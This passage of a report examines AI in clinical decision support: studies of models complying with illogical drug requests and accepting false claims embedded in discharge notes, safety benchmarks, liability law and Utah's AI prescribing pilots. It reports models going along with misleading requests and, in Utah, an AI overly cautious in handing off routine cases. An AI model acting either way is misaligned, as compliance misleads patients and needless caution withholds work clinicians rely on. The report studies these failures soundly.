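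The library's automatic checks would not catch this. They test things like file format and whether the bundled programs are readable, and leave the substance of the guidance to human reviewers. Kassis and colleagues also warn that an assistant may read the right file and still skip a stop condition. They did not measure how often this happens, so their count is evidence about how people write limits but not about whether models obey them.

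### Tests of compliance with bad requests

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would comply with requests that they had the information to identify as illogical. The requests used pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug. One claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a message telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Acetaminophen is the active ingredient in Tylenol, so the advice is illogical and could mislead anyone who followed it.

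The researchers first confirmed that the models could match the names, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 70B, the most resistant of the five models, complied with more than half. The failure was therefore in how the models used their knowledge, and a pharmacology exam would not have revealed it.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected far more of the requests, 94%, when the researchers told them that they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first. Further training on examples of illogical requests also worked, even on subjects the examples did not cover. These results support writing an explicit duty to object into a hospital's instruction, as the specimen does. But the requests were for a message to the public and did not come from a clinician with a patient, so the results do not show how readily a model would approve a dangerous order.

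Omar and colleagues addressed that question more closely in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models false medical claims in different settings. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, but nearly half of those inserted into realistic hospital discharge notes, compared with about 9% of those taken from social media. Adding a senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance only slightly. The style of a hospital document seems to have influenced the models more than the endorsement did, which is worrying for the lisinopril case, where the wrong dose appears in a genuine order.

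GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, so Chen's rates should not be applied to current products. OpenAI has published test scenarios for its Model Spec and reports broad improvement across successive models, though it notes that the comparison slightly favors newer models because it judges older ones by rules written after their release. General compliance with a company's own rules is also weak evidence of how a model will handle medication orders. A hospital would learn more by testing its chosen model on a few hundred orders, using the hospital's own instructions.

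### Tests of caution and omission

A model can also harm patients by saying too little. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests for this as well as for wrong statements. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its more than 48,000 scoring criteria. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct points for recommending an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria.

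OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored about 32%, and GPT-5, released that August, reached 46%. Some conversations test whether the model seeks missing information, recognizes emergencies, and adjusts its answer for a professional or a layperson. The last of these tests bears directly on the nurse's question, because the reply a ward nurse needs would confuse many patients.

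The overall score is less informative about safety because a long answer can earn points on a dozen minor criteria and still omit the most important instruction. OpenAI also designed the test, sells some of the models ranked and used one of its own models as the grader, although outside physicians wrote the criteria and OpenAI published them.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) addressed the problem of weighting using 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and specialists rated how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers used these ratings to score 31 models both for harmful recommendations and for failing to recommend something the patient needed.

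The worst models made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors. The best models outscored generalist physicians on safety by 9.7 percentage points. Scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability predicted safety only moderately well. No patient received the advice, so the ratings are estimates of what would have happened if someone had followed it.

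A model can omit important information even when it isn't too cautious. It may write three confident pages and leave out a blood test, just as AMIE did not tell a patient when to go to the hospital. But an instruction that forbids too much will itself cause omissions, and a professional who reads the output is less likely to notice an omission than a bad suggestion.

### Why both failures belong in one test

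Suppose a hospital tests three assistants on 1,000 medication orders, of which 50 contain a serious mistake.

| Assistant | Wrong orders questioned (of 50) | Correct orders questioned (of 950) | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | No objections |
| Questions everything | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Questions selectively | 45 | 38 | 54% |

The second assistant would score perfectly on a test made up only of wrong orders, like the requests in Chen's experiment, and the first would score perfectly on a test made up only of correct ones. A developer who trained against either test alone could make the product worse while its published results improved. Chen and colleagues recognized this risk and checked whether their retrained models still complied with reasonable requests.

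The assistant's usefulness also depends on how many orders are wrong. If only 5 orders in 1,000 were wrong, the selective assistant would question four or five of them along with about 40 correct ones. Only about one in ten of its objections would be justified, and nurses might begin to ignore them, as clinicians do with older drug alerts. A test with many planted mistakes can therefore make an assistant look more useful than it will be on a ward.

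Pairs of nearly identical cases would show what the assistant's answers depend on. The hospital could submit the lisinopril order at 10 mg and at 100 mg, and repeat the 100 mg order with a first-year resident and a head of cardiology as the prescriber. The reply should change with the dose but not with the prescriber's rank. The large morphine dose could appear once with a record of gradual increases and once for a patient who has never taken an opioid. Reviewers would also need to score the content of each objection, because a reply could correctly call 100 mg too high but omit the most urgent part, which is telling the nurse to hold the 9:00 tablets.

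## Disagreement between clinician and system, and who answers for the result

A nurse who holds a dose because an AI assistant objects to it, or gives it despite the objection, may have to justify the choice to an employer or a court. California's AB 2575 would have given health workers some protection in both situations. The legislature passed it on August 31, 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, the same day he signed AB 1979, the state's law on clinicians' independent judgment.

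### California's vetoed bill on overrides

Half of the bill concerned employers. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on a decision support system. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, exercise independent judgment and follow the employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept the system's output. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse for skipping a required call to the pharmacist, but not simply for breaking a rule against overriding the sepsis alarm.

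The other half of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits. Suppose a program recommends ten times the right dose, a physician signs the order, and the patient sues the program's developer. The developer might argue that the physician's failure to catch the mistake was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal link between the developer's error and the injury. If the argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing. The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from making this argument. These defendants could still have asked a jury to assign part of the fault to the physician and shown that they warned the hospital about the system's limits. The final text made an exception for licensed individuals facing malpractice suits, so a physician who had chosen the software for a small practice could still have used the argument.

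This half of the bill would probably have changed less than either side implied. Courts generally treat later negligence as a superseding cause only if it was highly unusual, and the experiments with planted errors show that it is not unusual for physicians to accept wrong advice. California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) notes. The bill would still have spared patients a legal fight over the point.

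In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assembly Member Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said that workers get blamed if they follow a mistaken system and risk retaliation if they override it. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill with the state labor federation, added that nurses have a duty to speak up when they think something will harm a patient. National Nurses United argued in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the bill would stop companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool.

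Hospitals worried about the opposite mistake. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) claims that a hospital could take no corrective action against a clinician who wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and harms a patient. The association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians, extends the objection to peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's errors. Neither claim fits the final text well, since it preserved the duty to meet the standard of care and the powers of courts and licensing boards. But the hospitals had identified a real difficulty. If a nurse examines a patient and wrongly decides that the sepsis alarm is false, the override and the poor care are the same act, and the hospital would have had to persuade the state's Labor Commissioner that it was punishing only the poor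 care.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom found the "solely based on" test impractical and also thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The bill said the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met those standards, but in practice it would be hard to tell whether a hospital's complaint about a nurse's care was genuine without forming a view of that care. The word "solely", which the April amendments had added to meet opponents' concerns, also weakened the protection, because an employer can usually find a second reason for dismissing someone.

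Neither of these reasons applies to the half of the bill on lawsuits, but a California governor cannot sign only part of a policy bill. Newsom praised the bill's goals and asked legislators to return to them. He also signed SB 947, which from July 2027 will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. A hospital will therefore need more than a program's count of overrides to dismiss a nurse, though the rule does not protect the override itself.

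### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Where no special statute applies, a patient who sues a physician for malpractice has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied these rules to physicians who receive advice from AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. The result depends on whether the advice was right, whether the physician followed it, and whether it matched the standard of care.

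| What the physician did | If the advice matched the standard of care | If the advice departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Followed wrong advice | Injury, but probably no liability | Injury and probable liability |
| Rejected right advice | Injury and probable liability | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Rejected wrong advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

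In both cases where the physician is probably liable, the physician departed from standard care and the patient was injured. Whether the physician agreed with the software does not by itself affect liability. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm what the physician would have done anyway, which wastes any information the software provides beyond what the profession already knows.

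Suppose a system recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients, and that treatment would injure four of them while the usual one would injure ten. A physician who follows the system prevents six injuries but may be liable for the other four. One who ignores it is probably not liable for any of the ten. This incentive to ignore the system is less perverse when nobody yet knows whether the unusual treatment is better, because the standard of care then protects patients from untested ideas. The incentive does harm when good evidence exists and the profession has been slow to act on it.

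The table also depends on everyone being able to tell what the standard of care is. Specialist societies publish guidelines, but hospitals sometimes depart from them for local reasons, such as resistant infections. Two expert witnesses may disagree about whether a dose was ordinary, in which case the jury has to decide.

### How mock jurors judge physicians

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the theory in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants were easier on the physician who accepted it, as the table predicts. But when it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect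 the physician. Participants apparently took the system's advice as some evidence of what a reasonable physician would do, so juries may discourage useful nonstandard care less than legal theory suggests.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper penalty for disagreement. In one story a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in another a lung cancer. Without AI, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient over the bleed and 65.2% over the cancer. These shares rose to 72.9% and 78.7% when AI had detected the problem. When the AI had missed it too, they were 50.0% and 63.5%, too close to the figures without AI to show that its agreement protected the radiologist. Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI raised false alarms, most clearly in the case of the bleed.

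A later experiment by the same group varied only whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's finding. About three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read it only afterward, compared with about half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's finding may therefore protect a physician in court even when it does little to improve accuracy.

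These participants read a short account online, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The direction of the radiology results is still plausible, because a dismissed alert leaves a dated record that a plaintiff's lawyer can show the court. A product that interrupts constantly will produce many such records, most of them for alerts that were right to dismiss. A hospital that tracks its system's false alarms can explain this to a jury, which may help protect its physicians from liability.

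### Claims against hospitals and makers

Patients can also sue the hospital for choosing, installing or supervising a system carelessly, or the maker for a defective product, though US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Makers of drugs and devices can rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which they meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. A maker of decision support would probably invoke the doctrine too. FDA's fourth criterion would help, because the maker could argue that a program that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice has informed them properly. But a warning does not excuse every design defect. Makers of exempt software also lack a defense that some device makers have, because their products have not gone through FDA's most demanding form of approval, which blocks many state-law claims.

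Few judgments yet show how courts will apply these rules to AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found 51 US cases about physical injuries linked to software, in medicine and elsewhere, and few concerned AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), which involved ordinary software, a surgeon wanted continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient after an operation. The patient suffered brain damage and argued that the ordering screen's default settings had delayed the monitoring. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software's maker after a lower court had rejected it without a trial. A user's mistake therefore does not necessarily end the maker's responsibility if the design made that mistake likely.

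The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must still show a defect and a causal link, though courts may presume them when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

### When ignoring the system becomes negligent

Following custom has never been a complete defense in US law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Medical malpractice law has deferred more to professional custom, but that is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement that shifts some weight from what physicians usually do to what is reasonable.

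Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a system demonstrably diagnoses better than physicians, malpractice law may come to require its use. The physician in the invented example would then be liable for ignoring the advice but not for following it. Patients would benefit at first. But insurers and hospitals would see little reason to pay for a physician whose disagreement can only add legal risk, and might leave diagnosis to the machine. Physicians would get less practice at diagnosis, there would be fewer human diagnoses for training and checking new systems, and it would be hard to tell when a system had gone wrong. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau would change the law in advance to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis.

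Their prediction depends on how a court interprets "better". A system can diagnose better on average but worse for patients with a rare disease, and a physician who can explain why a particular patient is different should still have a good defense. Their remedy of preserving human participation may also harm some patients today to protect others later. In the invented clinic of 1,000 cases, giving the clinician the final say added errors once the system became accurate enough. A hospital could maintain its physicians' diagnostic skills with less harm to patients by having them diagnose a sample of cases without the system, while the system still checks every one.

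Physicians don't appear to expect the law to excuse them. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. Each played the attending physician at a large hospital, deciding on a patient's dose with a mock-up of the tool on screen. The physicians considered how the tool would affect their colleagues, institution and profession as well as their patients, but they said they would avoid using its output where the design left their legal position unclear.

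Nineteen interviews about a hypothetical tool cannot show how common this view is or what physicians would do under pressure. They do suggest that uncertainty about liability can lead physicians to close the tool, an effect that never appears in lawsuits because no injured patient then has a claim against the software. Mansi and colleagues recommend designing tools to provide information that reduces this uncertainty. For instance, a tool could show whether a recommended dose follows a national guideline, a hospital protocol or neither, so the physician would know which column of the liability table applies. Clearer information would probably help more than a sterner reminder of responsibility, which made no difference to diagnostic accuracy in Liu and Wu's experiment.

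### A suspected clot in the lung

A woman comes to an emergency department with sharp chest pain three weeks after a knee replacement. Her pulse is 108. The system flags a likely pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung and can kill within hours. The physician presses on her ribs, reproduces the pain and concludes that she strained a muscle using her crutches. The physician dismisses the flag, which nobody has told her about, and prepares to send her home with painkillers.

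The usual argument for the physician's authority begins with the fact that the physician has examined the patient, while the system has read only her chart, which may mention neither the crutches nor the tender ribs. Both are evidence for a strain, but a tender chest does not rule out a clot. The Wells score, which emergency physicians commonly use to choose a test, gives her 1.5 points for recent surgery and 1.5 for a pulse above 100, plus 3 if the physician thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation. The system's assessment would add those 3 points for a total of 6, and any score above 4 calls for a CT scan. The physician's assessment leaves her at 3, which still calls for a D-dimer, a blood test that can usually exclude a clot if it is negative. The physician's extra knowledge is therefore a reason to start with the blood test, but not to send her home without it.

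Accountability is a better argument for leaving the decision with the physician. The physician must sign the discharge, explain it to the patient and answer for it if she collapses that night, and software can do none of these things. This responsibility ought to make the physician careful to record why the flag was wrong, though it doesn't make the diagnosis right.

A patient's trust matters too, partly for practical reasons. She may describe her symptoms more fully to a physician who listens, and be more willing to return if told to. But she trusts the physician to mention serious doubts as well as to reassure her. If she later learns from her records that the physician dismissed a warning without telling her, she may trust both that physician and the next one less.

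Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement": a physician may proceed if their diagnosis matches the system's but must ask another physician if it differs. This saves human second opinions for the cases where they are most useful and leaves people responsible for the result. In the emergency department, a colleague might spend five minutes with the patient and order the D-dimer. The colleague's opinion would be more useful if they examined the patient before hearing either view.

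The rule does not help when the physician and the system make the same mistake. A tired physician can also avoid the extra work by agreeing with the system. To distinguish real agreement from simply giving in, the hospital would have to record the physician's diagnosis before showing the flag. A rural clinic may have no second physician at three in the morning, and even a large department could not spare one for every weak alert. For this patient, the blood test would also be more informative than a colleague's opinion. Disagreement should probably trigger whatever check is quickest and most informative, with a second physician consulted where no such test exists.

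In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. When a system fails, they take the blame even though they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had minutes to understand an unfamiliar emergency.

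The physician in the emergency department is in a different position if there was time to think and an ordinary blood test was available. It would then be fair to blame the physician for sending the patient home. It would be less fair if the hospital allowed four minutes per patient and the system had already raised 30 flags that shift, 28 of them false, because the hospital would have created conditions in which someone was bound to dismiss a true one. Elish's account doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine, but it implies that investigators should ask who set the pace and the alert threshold before dividing the fault.

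### What the patient is owed

However the law treats software, the patient is owed a proper assessment of a dangerous possibility. If the physician orders the blood test because of the flag, the physician should tell her that it checks for a clot. If the physician still prefers not to test, the patient has a stronger claim to an explanation, because she will bear the risk at home.

US law gives that claim uneven support. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) concluded that existing doctrine would seldom make a physician liable merely for failing to disclose the use of AI. Consent law mostly concerns treatments that a physician proposes, and this physician proposes none for a clot. The Wisconsin case *Jandre* (2012) went further. An emergency physician had diagnosed a man's drooping face as Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve, without telling him that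 an ultrasound could help rule out a stroke. He had a stroke days later. A jury found that the physician had not been negligent in the diagnosis but should have told him about the test, and the state's supreme court upheld the verdict. The legislature narrowed the duty the following year, so physicians there need not discuss treatment options for conditions they have left out of their diagnosis.

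Limiting disclosure to patients is sensible in some cases. Physicians consider and reject many possibilities during a visit, and a patient who heard all of them might be frightened into scans that expose her to radiation and contrast dye for little benefit. If most flags are false, reporting each one would also make the software seem more reliable than it is. These reasons are persuasive for a trivial alert, or for a suspected clot after a negative D-dimer in a patient at low risk, but they are weak when the condition could kill her within hours and nobody has done the test that would exclude it.

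In that situation the physician could say, "I think you've strained a muscle. Our software flagged a possible blood clot in your lung. I think that's unlikely, because pressing on your ribs causes the same pain, but a blood test could help rule it out." This takes less than half a minute and gives the patient a real choice. The physician could leave out the software and still convey the most important facts, unless the patient asks how the possibility of a clot came up, or the system has a good record with patients like her and its disagreement might reasonably change her mind. The physician should also tell her which symptoms mean she must call an ambulance.

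Telling the patient about the system's flag can become another way of shifting the blame. A physician who mentions the flag, omits the test and records that the patient "agreed to go home" has left her to settle a disagreement between physician and system that she has no training to judge. If the standard of care calls for a D-dimer, the physician should recommend one, even after telling the patient about the flag.

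## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is testing AI systems that issue prescriptions. At first a physician approves each one, but later physicians check only a sample after the drugs have gone out, whereas the emergency physician who suspected a strained muscle could overrule the system before it affected the patient. The state's first program, for renewing prescriptions, went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026. Since October 2026 the pilots have also included first-time prescriptions for acne.

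### What Utah agrees not to enforce

A 2024 state law, SB 149, created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. In such an agreement, the office and the agency that regulates the field promise not to enforce particular state rules against one company's use of AI. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the first term can last up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The Utah Legislature (2024) also requires each agreement to list safeguards and limit how the company uses its AI, for example by capping the number of users.

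The health technology company Doctronic signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. Its text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. Under the agreement, the division will not penalize Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorizes a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription. The AI must follow the state's telehealth law but is exempt from some requirements, such as keeping a medical record and making it available to the patient.

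The agreement also protects clinicians who work for Doctronic. The division will not discipline a clinician for relying on the AI if the clinician's only part in the renewal is to be its named prescriber, with no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which cites the physician's name on every refill as a sign that someone accountable stands behind it and describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". An injured patient can still sue the physician, but the division has agreed to waive the discipline a physician would normally face for lending their name to prescriptions they never read.

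All other laws still apply, including malpractice, privacy and federal law. The agreement does not cover Doctronic's other services. The office says that companies must have insurance for harm their AI causes, or set aside their own funds to cover it, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The office can end an agreement at any time.

### Renewing lisinopril through Doctronic

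Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes lisinopril, so the patient with a week of tablets left could use the service. Most of the drugs treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list includes blood thinners but no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for more recent prescriptions. If a physician has since raised the dose, the system hands the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory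 tests the drug requires.

The AI approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines. It must hand over cases that are complex or contain conflicting information, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

A physician with half an hour to handle 60 requests could not ask nearly as many questions as the system does. But the agreement's description of this process names only one outside medical record, Surescripts, so the system appears to depend on the patient for everything else. A patient might truthfully say that they had a blood test last month without knowing that their potassium was 5.9.

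The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians would approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every renewal afterward. From then on, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

### The licensing board's objection

The state's medical licensing board, which advises the division, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members wrote to the state on April 20, 2026, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, though KSL dates the letter to March. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a new judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

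The state declined the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and it was operating safely because a physician still approved every refill. The physicians' approval was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not address the objection to the later phases, which are meant to remove that approval. The department also assumed that the physicians would catch the AI's mistakes, which the experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt. It complained that board members had acted outside a public meeting, but it invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

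The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list. It also stopped counting all drugs together, so each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before physicians stop checking that group in advance. Under the original rule, the AI could have renewed blood thinners without a physician's prior approval even if the first 250 renewals had included only a handful of them. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

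### Doctronic's early results

After about three months, Doctronic had sent the state two monthly reports. The office reports on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security review found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

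The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned round-the-clock service, help in several languages and fewer delays. Zach Boyd, who heads the office, told KSL that the AI had been overly cautious and often sent physicians uncontroversial cases. Erring toward caution is safer at the start, but the system will save physicians little time if it keeps sending them such cases.

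Doctronic's application relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Nobody had independently reviewed the study, and it did not test refills. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

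The pilot was still in its first phase in April. By early July, KSL reported that physicians were reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The office's October FAQ describes the conditions for the second phase but does not report that Doctronic had met them. The agreement's first term ended that month, and the office said any continuation would need a new decision.

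### Legion, Nolla and the October pilots

A second agreement, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, April 2026). The AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

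The state announced three more pilots on October 5, 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions from a list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems and draft home exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Both companies need the state's approval before they reduce human review.

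Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest because its AI can start a treatment as well as renew one. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams, gels and other topical drugs, but it is not allowed to prescribe pills. "Hard stops" make it block or hand over anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a medical reason to avoid the drug.

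| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start or renew eight acne drugs |
| Physicians approve before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review all cases afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
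| Agreement needed to advance | Measured, but the agreement sets no figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) also reports that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. To advance, Nolla must also show that its AI missed no hard stops and get the office's approval. The office says that in pilots of this kind, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses automatic prescribing and restores full physician review.

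Nolla's 95% is a looser standard than Legion's, although starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than renewing one. The looser standard is reasonable because dermatologists can justifiably choose different creams for the same face, whereas a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision. The most likely side effects, such as redness and peeling, are also mild. But even if the cream is safe, mistaking another condition for acne in a photograph could delay the right treatment.

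The licensing board has gained influence since its dispute with the state. It now has a working group on AI that meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals. Nolla was the first company to meet with the board before approval, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. This is an improvement on Doctronic's agreement, which does not require reviewers to be independent of the company. The board still has no veto. State of Utah slides on the working group list remaining gaps, including the lack of a standard way to report near misses and of a framework for judging an AI's competence.

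### What 100 reviewed cases can show

Suppose the physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The 95% confidence interval for the system's true rate of agreement would run from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 93% would still meet the 95% target about 29% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would miss it about 21% of the time. The office's FAQ describes pilots showing this agreement "across hundreds of cases". With 285 agreements in 300 cases, the interval would narrow to between 92% and 97%.

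Rare errors are harder to find. If Nolla made a serious error once in 200 cases, the chance that its reviewers would have none to find in the 100 cases of the first phase would be 0.995^100, or about 61%. Over all 500 cases in the first two phases, the chance would be about 8%.

Even 500 cases without a serious error would not rule out a fairly high rate of serious errors. When no event occurs in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.6%, or 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The state can reasonably accept this uncertainty for acne creams, because most mistakes do little damage, but the same 500 cases would be poor evidence for letting an AI renew blood thinners.

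The monthly samples have a similar weakness. If the AI sends 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain a serious error, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. A 5% sample, the smallest Doctronic's agreement permits, will miss all five about 77% of the time. Repeated samples will eventually reveal a recurring problem, but by then many patients may have taken the wrong drug. Reviewers could find errors sooner by checking a larger share of prescriptions for riskier drugs and for patients with several conditions.

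### Why agreement isn't correctness

These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every error, but the pilots mainly measure concordance, the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician agree. The AI and the clinician can agree because both missed the same thing. If the lisinopril patient's potassium result is missing from the screen, both may approve the renewal, and the case would then count as a success.

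Agreement can be high because most requests are fine. Suppose four of Legion's first 250 patients should not get a renewal. A program that approved all 250 would agree with perfectly careful physicians 98.4% of the time, above the required 98%, yet miss all four patients the check is meant to catch. Nolla's separate rule about missed hard stops is valuable because no number of easy cases can make up for one dangerous miss. However, the rule covers only the dangers that someone thought to list.

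The level of agreement in Doctronic's study depended heavily on what researchers compared. Treatment plans matched far more often than leading diagnoses, so in at least 18% of visits the AI and the clinician chose the same treatment for different diagnoses. This is often harmless, since two minor infections may need the same rest and fluids. But if one of the diagnoses was wrong, the shared plan could have been wrong too, or right by luck.

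An AI that disagrees with a clinician may still be right. In Doctronic's study, experts examined the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. A pilot that rewards only agreement could push an AI to copy its reviewers' habits, including bad ones.

Utah could learn more from the same cases if physicians recorded their decision before seeing the AI's, which might otherwise sway them. Nolla's two reviewers could also show how often physicians agree with each other, which would make the 95% figure easier to interpret. To find mistakes that everyone missed, the state would need to follow patients for weeks or months and count hospital visits, abnormal results and treatments that failed. Doctronic must report harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in a hospital may never tell the company that renewed the prescription.

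### Shortage and missed warning signs

Supporters argue that many Utahns have trouble reaching a clinician. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The shortage could get worse. Dan Liljenquist of the hospital system Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

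Delays can also harm patients. Someone who runs out of lisinopril may go without blood pressure treatment for weeks, and no count of AI errors would include this. The fair comparison is with the care patients get now, in which a clinician may sign after 30 seconds or not answer until the next month. Nolla expects to charge about $5 a month for the app and about $50 for custom-mixed medicines, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist.

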